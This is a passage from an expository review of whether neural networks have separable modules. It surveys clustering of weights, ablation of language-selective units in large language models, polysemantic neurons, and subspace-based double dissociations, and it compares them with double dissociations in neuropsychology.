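The differences are reliable but small. Even in the most clustered of these networks, about 70% of a typical group's connection weight (8.35 divided by 12) led outside the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

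The last row of the table is surprising because Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty made weights much more specialised. The results don't contradict each other, because the networks and tasks were different, but they are a reason not to treat clustered wiring and specialisation as the same thing.

Results for other networks were mixed. Pruned convolutional networks with three layers were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. A larger convolutional network, trained on small colour photographs and then pruned, was more clustered than its copies only if training included dropout. Six well-known image classifiers trained by other researchers were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, though sometimes only slightly (4.13 against 4.19 in one case). The results also depended on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided each of 40 pruned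 digit and clothing networks into two groups, none was significantly more clustered than its copies.

Filan and colleagues then investigated where the clusters come from. Networks that memorised random labels for random images scored 8.75, against 9.15 for shuffled copies, which made them about as clustered as networks that learned digits. When the dataset was too large to memorise, the networks did not become this clustered. Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns, even if what it learns has no natural parts.

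Another experiment bears on whether one network keeps two tasks apart. Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of the digits and pictures of vertical lines, which the networks had to count. If different regions handled the two kinds of picture, they expected these networks to be more clustered than those trained on either kind alone. The n-cut fell in between: 7.36 for lines, 8.88 for digits, and 7.96 or 8.26 for the mixtures, depending on how they assigned the labels. This is evidence against the idea that clusters form around kinds of input, though the line pictures were very artificial.

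The evidence for clusters was stronger when one task had separable parts. Some networks received two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, while others received two examples of the same digit and had to identify it. After pruning, both groups were more clustered than their shuffled copies, but the margin was wider for the adding networks (8.46 against 9.18, where lower means more clustered) than for the identifying networks (8.92 against 9.04).

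### Whether the clusters do recognisable jobs

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (also known as *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*), Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what such clusters do. They compared each cluster's neurons in a single layer with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from that layer.

One test was ablation, or switching clusters off. If a cluster does a job that nothing else in the network can do, switching it off should lower accuracy more than switching off a random set of neurons. In most of the networks, an unusually large number of clusters were important in this sense, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In a network trained on small colour photographs, the typical cluster mattered less than a random set, while in VGG-16, a larger network, it mattered more.

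Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster had something in common. They used an optimisation procedure to generate an image that activated the whole cluster as strongly as possible. In most networks, this procedure activated clusters more strongly than random sets of neurons, which suggests that a cluster's neurons respond to related features. But the clusters didn't correspond to the categories the networks had to recognise. When a cluster was ablated, the damage usually varied less across categories than when a random set was ablated.

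These results are consistent with a network whose clusters detect visual features that many categories share. That would be a kind of specialisation, but not a separate mechanism for each category. The tests also can't show what a cluster does. Hod and colleagues present them as a way to screen for groups worth studying further.

### Wiring in transformers

These early studies covered only image classifiers, and their method doesn't transfer easily to language models. A graph of fixed weights leaves out the routing done by attention, and the shared residual stream lets even distant parts of the model affect each other.

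Later work on transformers has mostly clustered smaller pieces. *MoEfication*, for example, grouped the neurons within each MLP block. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into k matching groups and measured

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

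With k groups, C would be about 1/k by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.60 for two groups (0.50 by chance) and 0.24 for four groups (0.25 by chance). An image network was also not far above chance. At least at this scale, ordinary training seems to produce very little clustering that this method can detect.

### Why clusters don't settle what the parts do

A search for the best division will find groups in almost any graph. Take 12 nodes in a ring, each joined only to its two neighbours. No part of the ring differs from any other, but cutting it into three arcs of four nodes gives

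Q = 3 × (3/12 − 1/9) ≈ 0.42,

which is higher than the score for the two triangles. Random graphs also score above zero, because some of their nodes have more connections to one another by accident and the search picks these out. The n-cut has the same problem. Assigning neurons to 12 equal groups at random would give about 11, but the search brought the shuffled copies of the pruned digit networks down to about 9.2.

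A score therefore means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, which kept the pattern of connections. These copies were more clustered than ordinary shuffled copies but less clustered than the trained networks. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which looks for modules in pruned networks layer by layer, adds a separate test for when its modularity score is close to zero.

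The groups also depend on how one decides which neurons belong together. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained more than 300 networks on handwritten digits. They linked neurons within a layer by similarity, rather than using the weights as edges, and then searched for the division with the highest Q. Four of their similarity measures were "upstream", such as whether two neurons respond to the same images, and four were "downstream", such as whether changes in the two neurons have the same effect on the output.

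The upstream measures produced broadly similar groups, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. For example, two neurons might both respond to a loop, while one raises the score for 8 and the other for 9. Whether they belong to the same module depends on whether modules are defined by what they detect or by what they produce. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it isn't evidence of anything the networks had learned.

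Dropout raised Q more than either of the weight penalties Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The neurons within a group had become near-copies of one another, perhaps because the next layer could then still get the information when dropout switched one of them off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clustered. If so, part of the effect in the table comes from redundancy, not from a division of labour.

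Even a correct map of the wiring can be misleading about function. The hand-written network S uses different neurons for its two tasks, but its graph has no separate clusters, because all three neurons connect to the same two inputs, the same cue and the same output. The signs and thresholds keep the tasks apart, but the graph leaves them out.

Béna and Goodman's experiments with two groups of neurons show the reverse case, clustered wiring without specialisation. The network received two handwritten digits, one per group, and had to output one of them. Which one depended on whether exactly one digit was odd, so each group only had to pass on whether its own digit was odd.

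In the first version of this work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman used groups of 100 neurons and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a group's output connections to see which digit it could identify, checked how far its activity depended on each digit, and searched for the small share of weights that was best at identifying one digit. By the first two measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups existed (Q above 0.49, where the maximum is 0.5). By the third, it rose substantially once fewer than about 11% existed (Q above 0.4). A network with Q = 0.35 could have almost no specialisation, so inferring function from a map of the brain's connections is also risky.

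The later experiments suggest that scarce resources encourage specialisation. Béna and Goodman varied the size of the groups and the number of connections between them, and specialisation was strongest when both were small. If each group received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most, because they were the group's only source of information about the other digit. If both groups received both digits, group size mattered most, and the groups specialised when neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone. They didn't specialise if the two digits were usually the same, because one digit was then a good predictor of the other.

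It is unclear what this implies for a large language model, which has billions of weights but also a great deal to learn. The measures also have limits. In some networks, one group made all the decisions and the other supplied it with information. The measures counted this as a lack of specialisation, though it is arguably a division of labour. Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. When the groups had many connections, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate, so the same group could look specialised or unspecialised depending on when one measured it.

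### Training networks to form clusters

Ordinary training produces only weak clusters, so some researchers have tried to create stronger ones. Filan and colleagues changed the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, weakened connections between neurons with different tags, strengthened those between neurons with the same tag, and then trained the network as usual. After pruning, the network's n-cut on the digit task was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for one with ordinary starting weights. Both networks recognised about 98% of new digits, so very different wiring can produce equally good behaviour. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

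Golechha and colleagues rewarded clusters throughout training. They fixed the groups in advance and subtracted the clustering measure C from the usual loss:

L = L_task − λC

Here λ sets how much the clusters count relative to the task. Training this way with four groups raised C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate groups in its weight matrices, and appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

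The groups did not become more specialised than those in ordinary networks. In an image classifier, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in a network trained without the extra term also specialised in particular categories. In Gemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by question type with or without the extra term, and the clustered version performed worse. This is possibly because Golechha and colleagues separated the groups only within individual matrices, and the next layer in a transformer can mix their outputs again.

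Clustering did make some analysis easier. Golechha and colleagues used automated pruning, which removes connections the network can do without, to find the circuit for each category in the image classifier. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more weights than those in the clustered one. The extra term penalises only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so removing those weights can't account for the difference, and the rest of the network must have reorganised. Smaller circuits are easier to study, even if the groups have no recognisable function. But this result comes from small image networks, because the pruning took too much computation to run on the language models.

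Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested the same kind of clustering term on harder image tasks. Adding the term lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.7% on a set of 100 categories of photographs and raised it slightly on a second set of 100 categories. They also measured how much information the most active of four groups of neurons gives about an image's category. On a scale from 0 to about 1.39, the score for the first set was 0.05 with clustering and 0.04 without.

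Their own method makes the groups compete for inputs rather than acting on the wiring. For each image, only the most active group stays on. Training rewards a clear winner for each image and equal use of the groups overall, without using the category labels to choose the winner. Accuracy was 57.8%, about the same as with clustering, but the score for information about the category rose to 0.65. Related categories, such as breeds of dog, tended to go to the same group. A small vision transformer showed a similar increase.

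The ablation results were less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the group that handled it most often, then removed the groups one at a time. In the layer used for the main comparison, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on a group's own categories and by 11 on the others. The gap was almost the same in an ordinary network, where the drops were 32 and 22 points. In the next layer, the gap was 18 points with competition and 7 in the ordinary network. Competition for inputs therefore seems to produce specialised groups better than clustering the weights does. But even in that layer, removing a group lowered accuracy on other categories by 9 points, which is a lot for a module that is supposed to be removable with little effect on other tasks.

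## Activity: neurons and directions that respond to one task

Researchers can also record a network's activity and look for parts that respond more to one task than to others. Neuroscientists found many of the human brain's specialised regions this way. Selectivity is only a correlation, so the more informative studies also ablate the selective parts.

### A localizer from brain imaging

In brain imaging, a localizer is a short experiment that finds a particular region in each person before the main experiment starts. To find the language regions, researchers compare the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and calculated a score for every unit:

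t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, and s_S and s_N are the standard deviations. A high score means the unit is reliably more active for sentences. The units with the highest scores made up the model's "language network".

A unit in this study is one entry of the residual stream after one layer, not a neuron in an MLP block. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

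AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated these units in ten models. Without the top 1%, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they ablated the same number of random units, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating only the top 0.125% lowered scores on three collections of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

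The damage made models much worse at judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and whether a text is positive or negative, but they lost less on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests depend more on other units. The models may also have scored lower on those tests to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

They also looked for units specialised in reasoning and in social understanding. For reasoning, they compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic. If the selected units support demanding thought, ablating them should reduce performance more on harder mathematics problems, but this happened in only three of ten models. For social understanding, they compared stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Ablating the selected units had a specific effect on questions about beliefs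 in four of ten models. The search used only the top 1% of units and one benchmark for each ability, and no model had more than 13 billion weights, so the negative results are weak evidence that such units don't exist.

Even the language units don't meet the definition of a module used here. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails every task presented in words. In the human brain, however, damage to the language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. The models show at most half of a double dissociation, and removing a part required for every task could produce the same result.

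### Whether the ablation itself does the damage

The language ablations may also be weaker evidence about language than they appear. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* explains that activations are rarely zero in normal operation, so setting them to zero can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. Later layers may then fail regardless of what the ablated units did. Replacing activations with their averages reduces this problem, and activation patching largely avoids it.

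Units with very large activations make this worse. In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest, so zeroing one disturbs the model much more than zeroing a typical entry. A random 1% of units would contain about 1% of these outliers, but the localizer could select most of them if their activations happened to differ between sentences and non-words. Random units are therefore a fair comparison only if their activations are about as large as those of the selected units.

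The reasoning and social experiments partly address this objection. They used the same kind of selection and ablation, but in most models ablating the selected units had no more effect than ablating random ones, so the procedure doesn't always break a model. However, both experiments contrasted two kinds of meaningful text, so they may not have selected the same outliers as a contrast with non-words. A better test would be to repeat the language experiment with averages instead of zeros, and with random units matched for size.

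The language units did respond as expected to new material. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words and for sentences with made-up content words, and least active for scrambled non-words. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. This is good evidence that the units are selective for language, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the ablations.

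### Grouping neurons without naming the tasks

A localizer can find only the functions that a researcher thought to contrast. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the functions from the data. The researchers recorded the activity of the MLP neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, on a varied set of instructions. This gave them a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Their method sorts the neurons and the texts into K groups at the same time, so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own group of texts.

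The method scores a division by multiplying two quantities:

ξ = average activation over all neuron–text pairs within the same group

B = K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|)

|Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in group k. Before calculating ξ, the researchers rescale each neuron's activity to make different neurons comparable. B is low if any group is very small, which stops the method from producing one huge group and several tiny ones. Starting from a standard clustering, the method moves each neuron to the group that raises the score most, then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

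With ten groups in the 3-billion-weight model, the method scored 20.8, compared with 12.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. This mainly shows that the method is good at maximising its own score. The researchers also report that its groups captured more meaningful topics than those from other methods.

The groups do not overlap because Yu and colleagues assign every neuron and every text to exactly one group "to simplify the problem". They note that earlier searches found considerable overlap between the neurons for different functions. They also choose the number of groups. In the smallest model, the average activation within groups rose from 0.465 with five groups to 1.048 with twenty, as one would expect when smaller groups can be chosen more selectively. As with clusters in the wiring, this kind of search returns groups whether or not the network has modules.

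### Neurons that serve two functions

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and researchers who study artificial networks call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) cites a well-known example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two functions can use exactly the same neurons and still be easy to separate, so mixed neurons alone do not show that the functions share a mechanism.

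Suppose a network needs a number a for one function and a number b for another, and stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2

n₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later layers can recover both numbers:

a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2

b = (n₁ − n₂)/√2

Each neuron contributes equally to both functions. But a and b lie along perpendicular directions in the neurons' joint activity, and an experimenter can remove either direction. Subtracting a/√2 from each neuron removes a and leaves b/√2 and −b/√2. The table shows what later layers recover if a = 3 and b = 1.

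| Part removed | n₁ | n₂ | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron n₁ | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron n₂ | 2.83 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction for a | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction for b | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron damages both functions, but removing a direction damages only one. A researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that this network has no modules, although it has two completely separate subspaces.

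A network can have mixed neurons without superposition, though the two are often confused. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The two-neuron example has mixed neurons but stores only two numbers in two dimensions. A third number would need a direction that isn't perpendicular to the others. If an experimenter removes one direction, a feature at an angle θ to it loses a share cos²θ of its strength. With three features at 120 degrees to one another, removing the direction of one therefore weakens each of the other two by a quarter. Under superposition, removing one module can thus weaken others, but only slightly if their directions are nearly perpendicular, as they can be in large networks. At 84 degrees the loss is about 1%.

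Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the concepts chosen to describe it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. It has one meaning if the categories are "mammal" and "plant", but two if the categories are species. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two small hand-built networks that classify points on a plane, one with single-meaning neurons and one with mixed neurons. Describing the points with axes turned by 45 degrees would reverse which network counts as having mixed neurons.

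### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Researchers first disputed this point over recurrent networks that perform simple laboratory tasks. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on a set of tasks like those that neuroscientists give to animals. To see whether different units served different tasks, they compared how much each unit's activity varied from trial to trial:

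FTV = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

This score, the fractional task variance, is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A score of 0.5 means the unit's variance is three times as large in A as in B.

Whether the units formed clusters depended on the function that turns a unit's summed input into its output. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, units formed clusters that specialised in particular tasks, and removing a cluster impaired those tasks. With tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, no such clusters formed. Yang's group concluded that the tanh networks lacked this modular structure.

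Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied how activity in such networks changes over time and found "dynamical motifs", patterns that carry out one step of a task and that several tasks share. For example, tasks that require remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states. In networks with only positive activations, clusters of units implemented the motifs, so removing a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its motif. The parts in these networks therefore correspond better to steps than to whole tasks. Driscoll's group also suggested that networks without clusters could have a similar structure that doesn't line up with single units.

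Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this suggestion. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and focused on two with little in common. In "Anti", the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on every task. When the activation function was softplus, 74% of units had a fractional task variance above 0.5 or below −0.5 for this pair, compared with 30% when it was tanh.

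### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues describe the activity of all the units as a vector h and look for a matrix Q that rearranges it:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first part should contain what task A needs, the second what task B needs, and the third everything else. Q has three degrees of freedom.

A permutation can only reorder the units, so it succeeds if each task has its own units. A rotation can mix units but preserves all lengths and angles. In the two-neuron example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate a and b. An invertible linear map can also stretch and slant the axes, so it can separate tasks whose directions aren't perpendicular. Invertible linear maps include all the rotations and all the permutations used here, so each level is easier to satisfy than the last.

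The researchers find Q by training it together with a simple readout for each task. The readout for A must produce the correct answers from z_A alone, and the readout for B from z_B alone. Then they run the original network on new trials. At every time step they apply Q, set z_A or z_B to zero, and convert the result back into unit activity before the network continues.

They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

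DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

The intended drops are the losses of accuracy on A when z_A is ablated and on B when z_B is ablated. The unintended drops are the losses on the other task in each case. The index approaches 1 if each ablation destroys performance on its intended task and leaves the other task unaffected. It is zero if either ablation doesn't lower accuracy on its intended task or if the unintended drops are too large.

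In tanh networks, choosing units by their fractional task variance gave an index of 0.00. A search for a better assignment of units gave 0.08, while rotations gave 0.37 and linear maps 0.47. Units that seemed specialised were therefore of little use for separating the tasks, but certain combinations of units were useful. In softplus networks, the index was 0.59 for single units, 0.73 for rotations and 0.70 for linear maps. Rotations are linear maps, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation, and the search evidently doesn't always find the best map.

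A tanh network with an index of 0.47 is still less cleanly divided than a softplus network is at the level of single units. The result is evidence of partial separation that ablating units would not reveal, but it doesn't show two independent networks.

The choice of output function may matter because softplus and ReLU act on each neuron separately and suppress negative values. In the two-neuron example, if a = 1 and b = 3, then n₂ is −1.41. A ReLU would replace it with zero, and later layers would recover 2 for both a and b. Training with rectified neurons may therefore favor giving functions their own neurons. Tanh lets negative values through and is almost a straight line near zero, so it can distort mixed directions less.

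### Whether a flexible map creates the modules it finds

A matrix for 256 units has 65,536 entries. With that much freedom, one might worry that the search could find a double dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this worry most thoroughly on a second task, in which a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour and a cue that tells it which to report. They trained ten tanh networks on it. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero, but linear maps separated motion from colour. On average, accuracy changed as follows:

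| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so removing the motion subspace left the network with almost no ability to report motion. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. Removing the remaining directions (last row of the table) harmed both tasks about equally, so the two tasks also share some machinery or backup information.

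For each of these networks, the researchers also tried 100 random maps that stretched the axes by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps. When they trained new maps on shuffled answers, the index was 0.010. These results rule out the possibility that any sufficiently flexible map produces a double dissociation. Both controls are fairly easy to pass, though, because random directions are unlikely to match anything the network uses, and shuffled answers contain no real pattern to learn.

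Pairs of tasks that should share a mechanism are a harder test. In "DM1", the network compares two stimuli. Another of the 11 tasks adds a delay between them, and a third adds a second set of stimuli that the network must ignore. The search had the same freedom and real answers to learn from, but when "DM1" was paired with either variant, the highest index was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The search's failure to separate these pairs makes its separation of "Anti" from "DM1" much more convincing. It also fits Driscoll's finding that tasks with a step in common use the same motif.

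Some parts of the procedure still favour finding modules. For the 11-task networks, the search began from units ranked by fractional task variance. The researchers estimated how selective the ablations would be every 100 rounds of training, then kept the map with the best estimate. The final figures come from new trials, which reduces the bias, and the overlapping pairs did not score highly despite going through the same selection.

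Removing z_A may also delete the answer to task A after shared steps have produced it, because the training rewards z_A for containing that answer. The double dissociation in hand-written network T arises this way. The index shows that the tasks depend on different directions somewhere, but it does not measure how many steps they share.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Saha and colleagues also looked for similar subspaces in trained vision and language models. There they tested retrieval rather than behaviour, checking whether items close together in a subspace share the right property.

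For vision, they made 10,000 test images by rendering 100 scenes in each of 100 painting styles. They wanted one subspace for content and another for style. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style and how many shared its content. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer. A style ratio of 7 means neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style seven times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did.

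| Type of map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models showed a similar pattern, but in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, both ratios stayed below 1.3 with every linear map. When the experimenters shuffled the labels for Swin-Base, the ratios returned to about 1. In another test, the method correctly failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, because the content determines the category.

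For language, one subspace had to group sentences with the same grammatical structure, and the other had to group sentences with the same meaning. In Pythia-410M, the structure subspace's advantage at finding sentences with matching structure was 0.33 with permutations, 0.85 with rotations and 0.94 with linear maps. A score of 1 means that the other subspace never succeeded. The meaning subspace's advantage at finding sentences with matching meaning was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. The result for meaning is less surprising, because paraphrases often share many words.

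These results are good evidence of where information is, but they don't show that the models depend on it. In the same paper's motion and colour networks, the researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion. It accounted for 77% of the variance, and a nearly perpendicular direction accounted for 76% for colour. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Only removing the larger subspaces, with around 15 dimensions each, affected what the networks could do. Similar ablations would be needed to show whether Swin-Base uses its content subspace to recognise objects, and whether Pythia needs its structure subspace to write grammatical sentences.

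### The case that single neurons are mostly clean

Since about 2023, many researchers have assumed that single neurons are too mixed to study and have relied on sparse autoencoders to find better units. Several publications in 2026 argue that this was at least partly a mistake.

The strongest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", since each can have its own role. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

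Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. Problems in the design of early image models were another cause. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the same model size and training data, raised the share to 99–100%.

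The 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be considered one theme or several.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of this problem by tracing which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. It then sorts these pathways into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had a single mode or one far more important than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Activity was also sparse. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's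 loss by only 2.9%.

That last result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so there is more to explain in each of the largest model's predictions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) says that how interpretable neurons look depends on the prompts used to test them. The choice of prompts matters most for unusual behaviour, which an ordinary sample of text may not contain.

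Researchers at Anthropic reached a conclusion similar to Goodfire's by looking at outputs. Each time an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these vectors into words and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed if judged by these inputs, but its output promotes the word "John" in both cases.

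The translation relies on the J-lens, which estimates how changing a middle layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many text positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, so individual readings may be wrong. Other evidence for using neurons doesn't depend on the J-lens. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computations takes no more MLP neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found that many neurons in small trained networks respond mainly to one cluster of inputs, although in its simplified data each cluster had its own axis, which makes specialisation easier.

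These findings differ from those of Saha and colleagues, who found little separation at the level of units, but the two groups measured different things. For language models, Saha and colleagues used entries of the residual stream, as did AlKhamissi and colleagues. Almost nothing in a transformer acts on one such entry at a time, so there is little reason to expect a function to line up with single entries. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, so there is more reason to expect functions to line up with single neurons. A model's MLP neurons can therefore specialize in separate tasks even when each entry of its residual stream is involved in many.

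Neurons with clear meanings wouldn't make a model modular either. The "John" neuron has one job, but the model uses it for questions about software and questions about the Bible. If most neurons are like this, two tasks could share many neurons even though every neuron has a clear meaning. A clear meaning also doesn't make a neuron sufficient for its job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do, though they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Their first post reports that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a researcher can interpret them one at a time, but the mechanism for recalling the fact is spread over all of them.

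## Damage: what selective loss of an ability shows

Long before anyone could ablate part of a language model, neuropsychologists studied people who had lost one ability but kept another after a stroke, injury or disease. They came to treat a double dissociation as their best evidence for separate modules, and researchers now often make the same inference about artificial networks.

### Two patients with opposite reading problems

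A classic example of selective loss comes from reading aloud. "Tint" is a regular English word because it sounds the way its spelling suggests, and "pint" is an irregular one. "Wint" is a non-word, but most readers can pronounce it. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with brain damage. KT read every regular word and non-word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest non-words.

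The usual explanation is that people can read a word aloud in two ways, either by looking up the whole word in memory or by turning its letters into sounds by rule. On this account, KT would have lost much of the memory route, and WB much of the rule route. Bullinaria points out that modules working one after the other could also explain these patients, so even if we accept that there are modules, the data don't show how they are arranged.

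KT's case alone would be weaker evidence, because some tasks are more fragile than others. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an example from Karl Lashley's work on rats. A rat's ability to run a complex maze suffered if it lost more than about 15% of its cortex, wherever the damage was, but its ability to run a simpler maze survived the loss of up to 50%. This difference doesn't show that rats have a module for complex mazes. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 with this problem in mind. If one injury impairs vision and spares touch, and an injury elsewhere does the reverse, the greater fragility of one ability can't explain both results.

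### Systems without modules that dissociate

A double dissociation does not prove that a system has modules, although Teuber wrote that one was needed for "conclusive proof". In 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice listed several kinds of system that have no modules and can still produce dissociations, including overlapping processing regions and maps. The visual cortex is a map, in which neighbouring places handle neighbouring parts of the visual field. Damage in one place can blind a person to things near the centre of their view, and damage in another to things further out, but the map is continuous between the two places. In the same year, Dunn and Kirsner showed that modules cannot always be inferred from a double dissociation.

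Two tasks can share nearly all of their processing and still dissociate. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. They don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. A few chemical differences between the foods are enough to produce the dissociation. The hand-written network T is similar, since its tasks differ only in the last step.

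Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they use all the same parts. Throwing a javelin and putting a shot both use the whole hand, but they press on different places, so a blister can ruin either one and spare the other, depending on where it is. In another of Chater's examples, healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on the board, while someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't pick fruit. This double dissociation comes entirely from how people compensate for their injuries.

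Davies accepts that the inference is logically invalid but says that neuropsychologists never needed it to be valid. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation of the evidence, and a double dissociation favours separate modules if the rival explanations are worse. Their reasoning also assumes that damage can remove or weaken parts of the system but can't add new ones. Because the two patients have different brains, it also has to assume that all healthy people have the same modules.

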